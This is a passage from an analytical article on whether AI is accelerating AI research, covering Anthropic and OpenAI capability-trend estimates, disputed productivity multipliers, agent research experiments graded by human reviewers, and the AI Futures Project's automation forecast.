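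Anthropic's models showed a larger jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the company's own estimates of how much faster its capability scores rose after a new release. Growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when measured from Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 when measured from Claude Opus 4.6. The speed-up changes from 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold with a one-model shift in the starting point because both figures rely heavily on one score, that of Claude Mythos Preview. The jump might be the start of faster growth or a single large improvement.

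### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a reliable estimate of the time AI saves researchers would not show how much it speeds up AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it observes, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. It puts the corresponding figure at around eightfold in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

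If we assume a constant elasticity, we can work out what each view implies for a true fourfold speed-up:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of labour that doubles progress | Progress if labour is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40-fold | 1.3 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8-fold | 1.6 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | about 5-fold | 1.8 times as fast |

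The same survey result can therefore support either a modest gain or a near doubling of progress. The Redwood Research post expresses doubt that the fourfold gain is real and predicts that powerful AI would arrive much sooner if it were. The disagreement is largely about how often researchers have to wait for experiments.

### Tests of harder research

Agents do very well when someone gives them a clear problem and a way to score their answers. In one Anthropic experiment, they studied how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of this gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However,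 people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a fixed score. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

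The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

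The agents also made little use of good advice. AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But that preference wouldn't explain the low grades, which reflected basic faults such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the same team plans to repeat such tests regularly to see how quickly better training and software overcome these weaknesses.

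### Whether execution compounds before insight does

These results suggest that agents have become good at carrying out research sooner than at deciding what to try. In OpenAI's November report, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, though OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. Execution was still uneven, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

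People still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named in the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

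Anthropic also sees some improvement in Claude's judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, then asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 per cent of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 64 per cent of the time. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, but the improvement between models is more informative.

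Anthropic argues that gains would compound even if AI never learned to choose good research directions, because most progress consists of scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it. The evidence supports the first step of this argument, that better models do more of this work, but doesn't yet show that each round of faster work makes the next round's gain larger. In the apple-picking model, agents that are good only at execution soon use up the improvements within their reach, and progress then depends on people finding new ones. Gains from execution could therefore compound for a while, but lasting acceleration would probably also require AI to get better at finding ideas.

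### The AI Futures Project's forecast

*Efficiency vs Capability* describes a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group expected AI research to be close to fully automated within a few years, and AI with better research judgement than any person was a prominent part of the forecast.

The forecast used a Jones-style equation with a single measure of research effort. In such a model, enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, and his own model requires AI to take over more kinds of tasks as well. But his model treats superhuman judgement only as a gain in efficiency, so it leaves out the kind of explosion the forecast stresses.

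The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked judgement most. They used models from the middle of 2026, and the work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that newer models may already be better. If research at the leading labs is speeding up as much as the forecast requires, capability scores should soon rise faster too. Twice Epoch AI's trend would be 28 points a year, compared with the 16.4 that OpenAI has reported. Even if scores rose that fast, forecasters would have to subtract the effect of additional computing power before crediting the increase to the loop.
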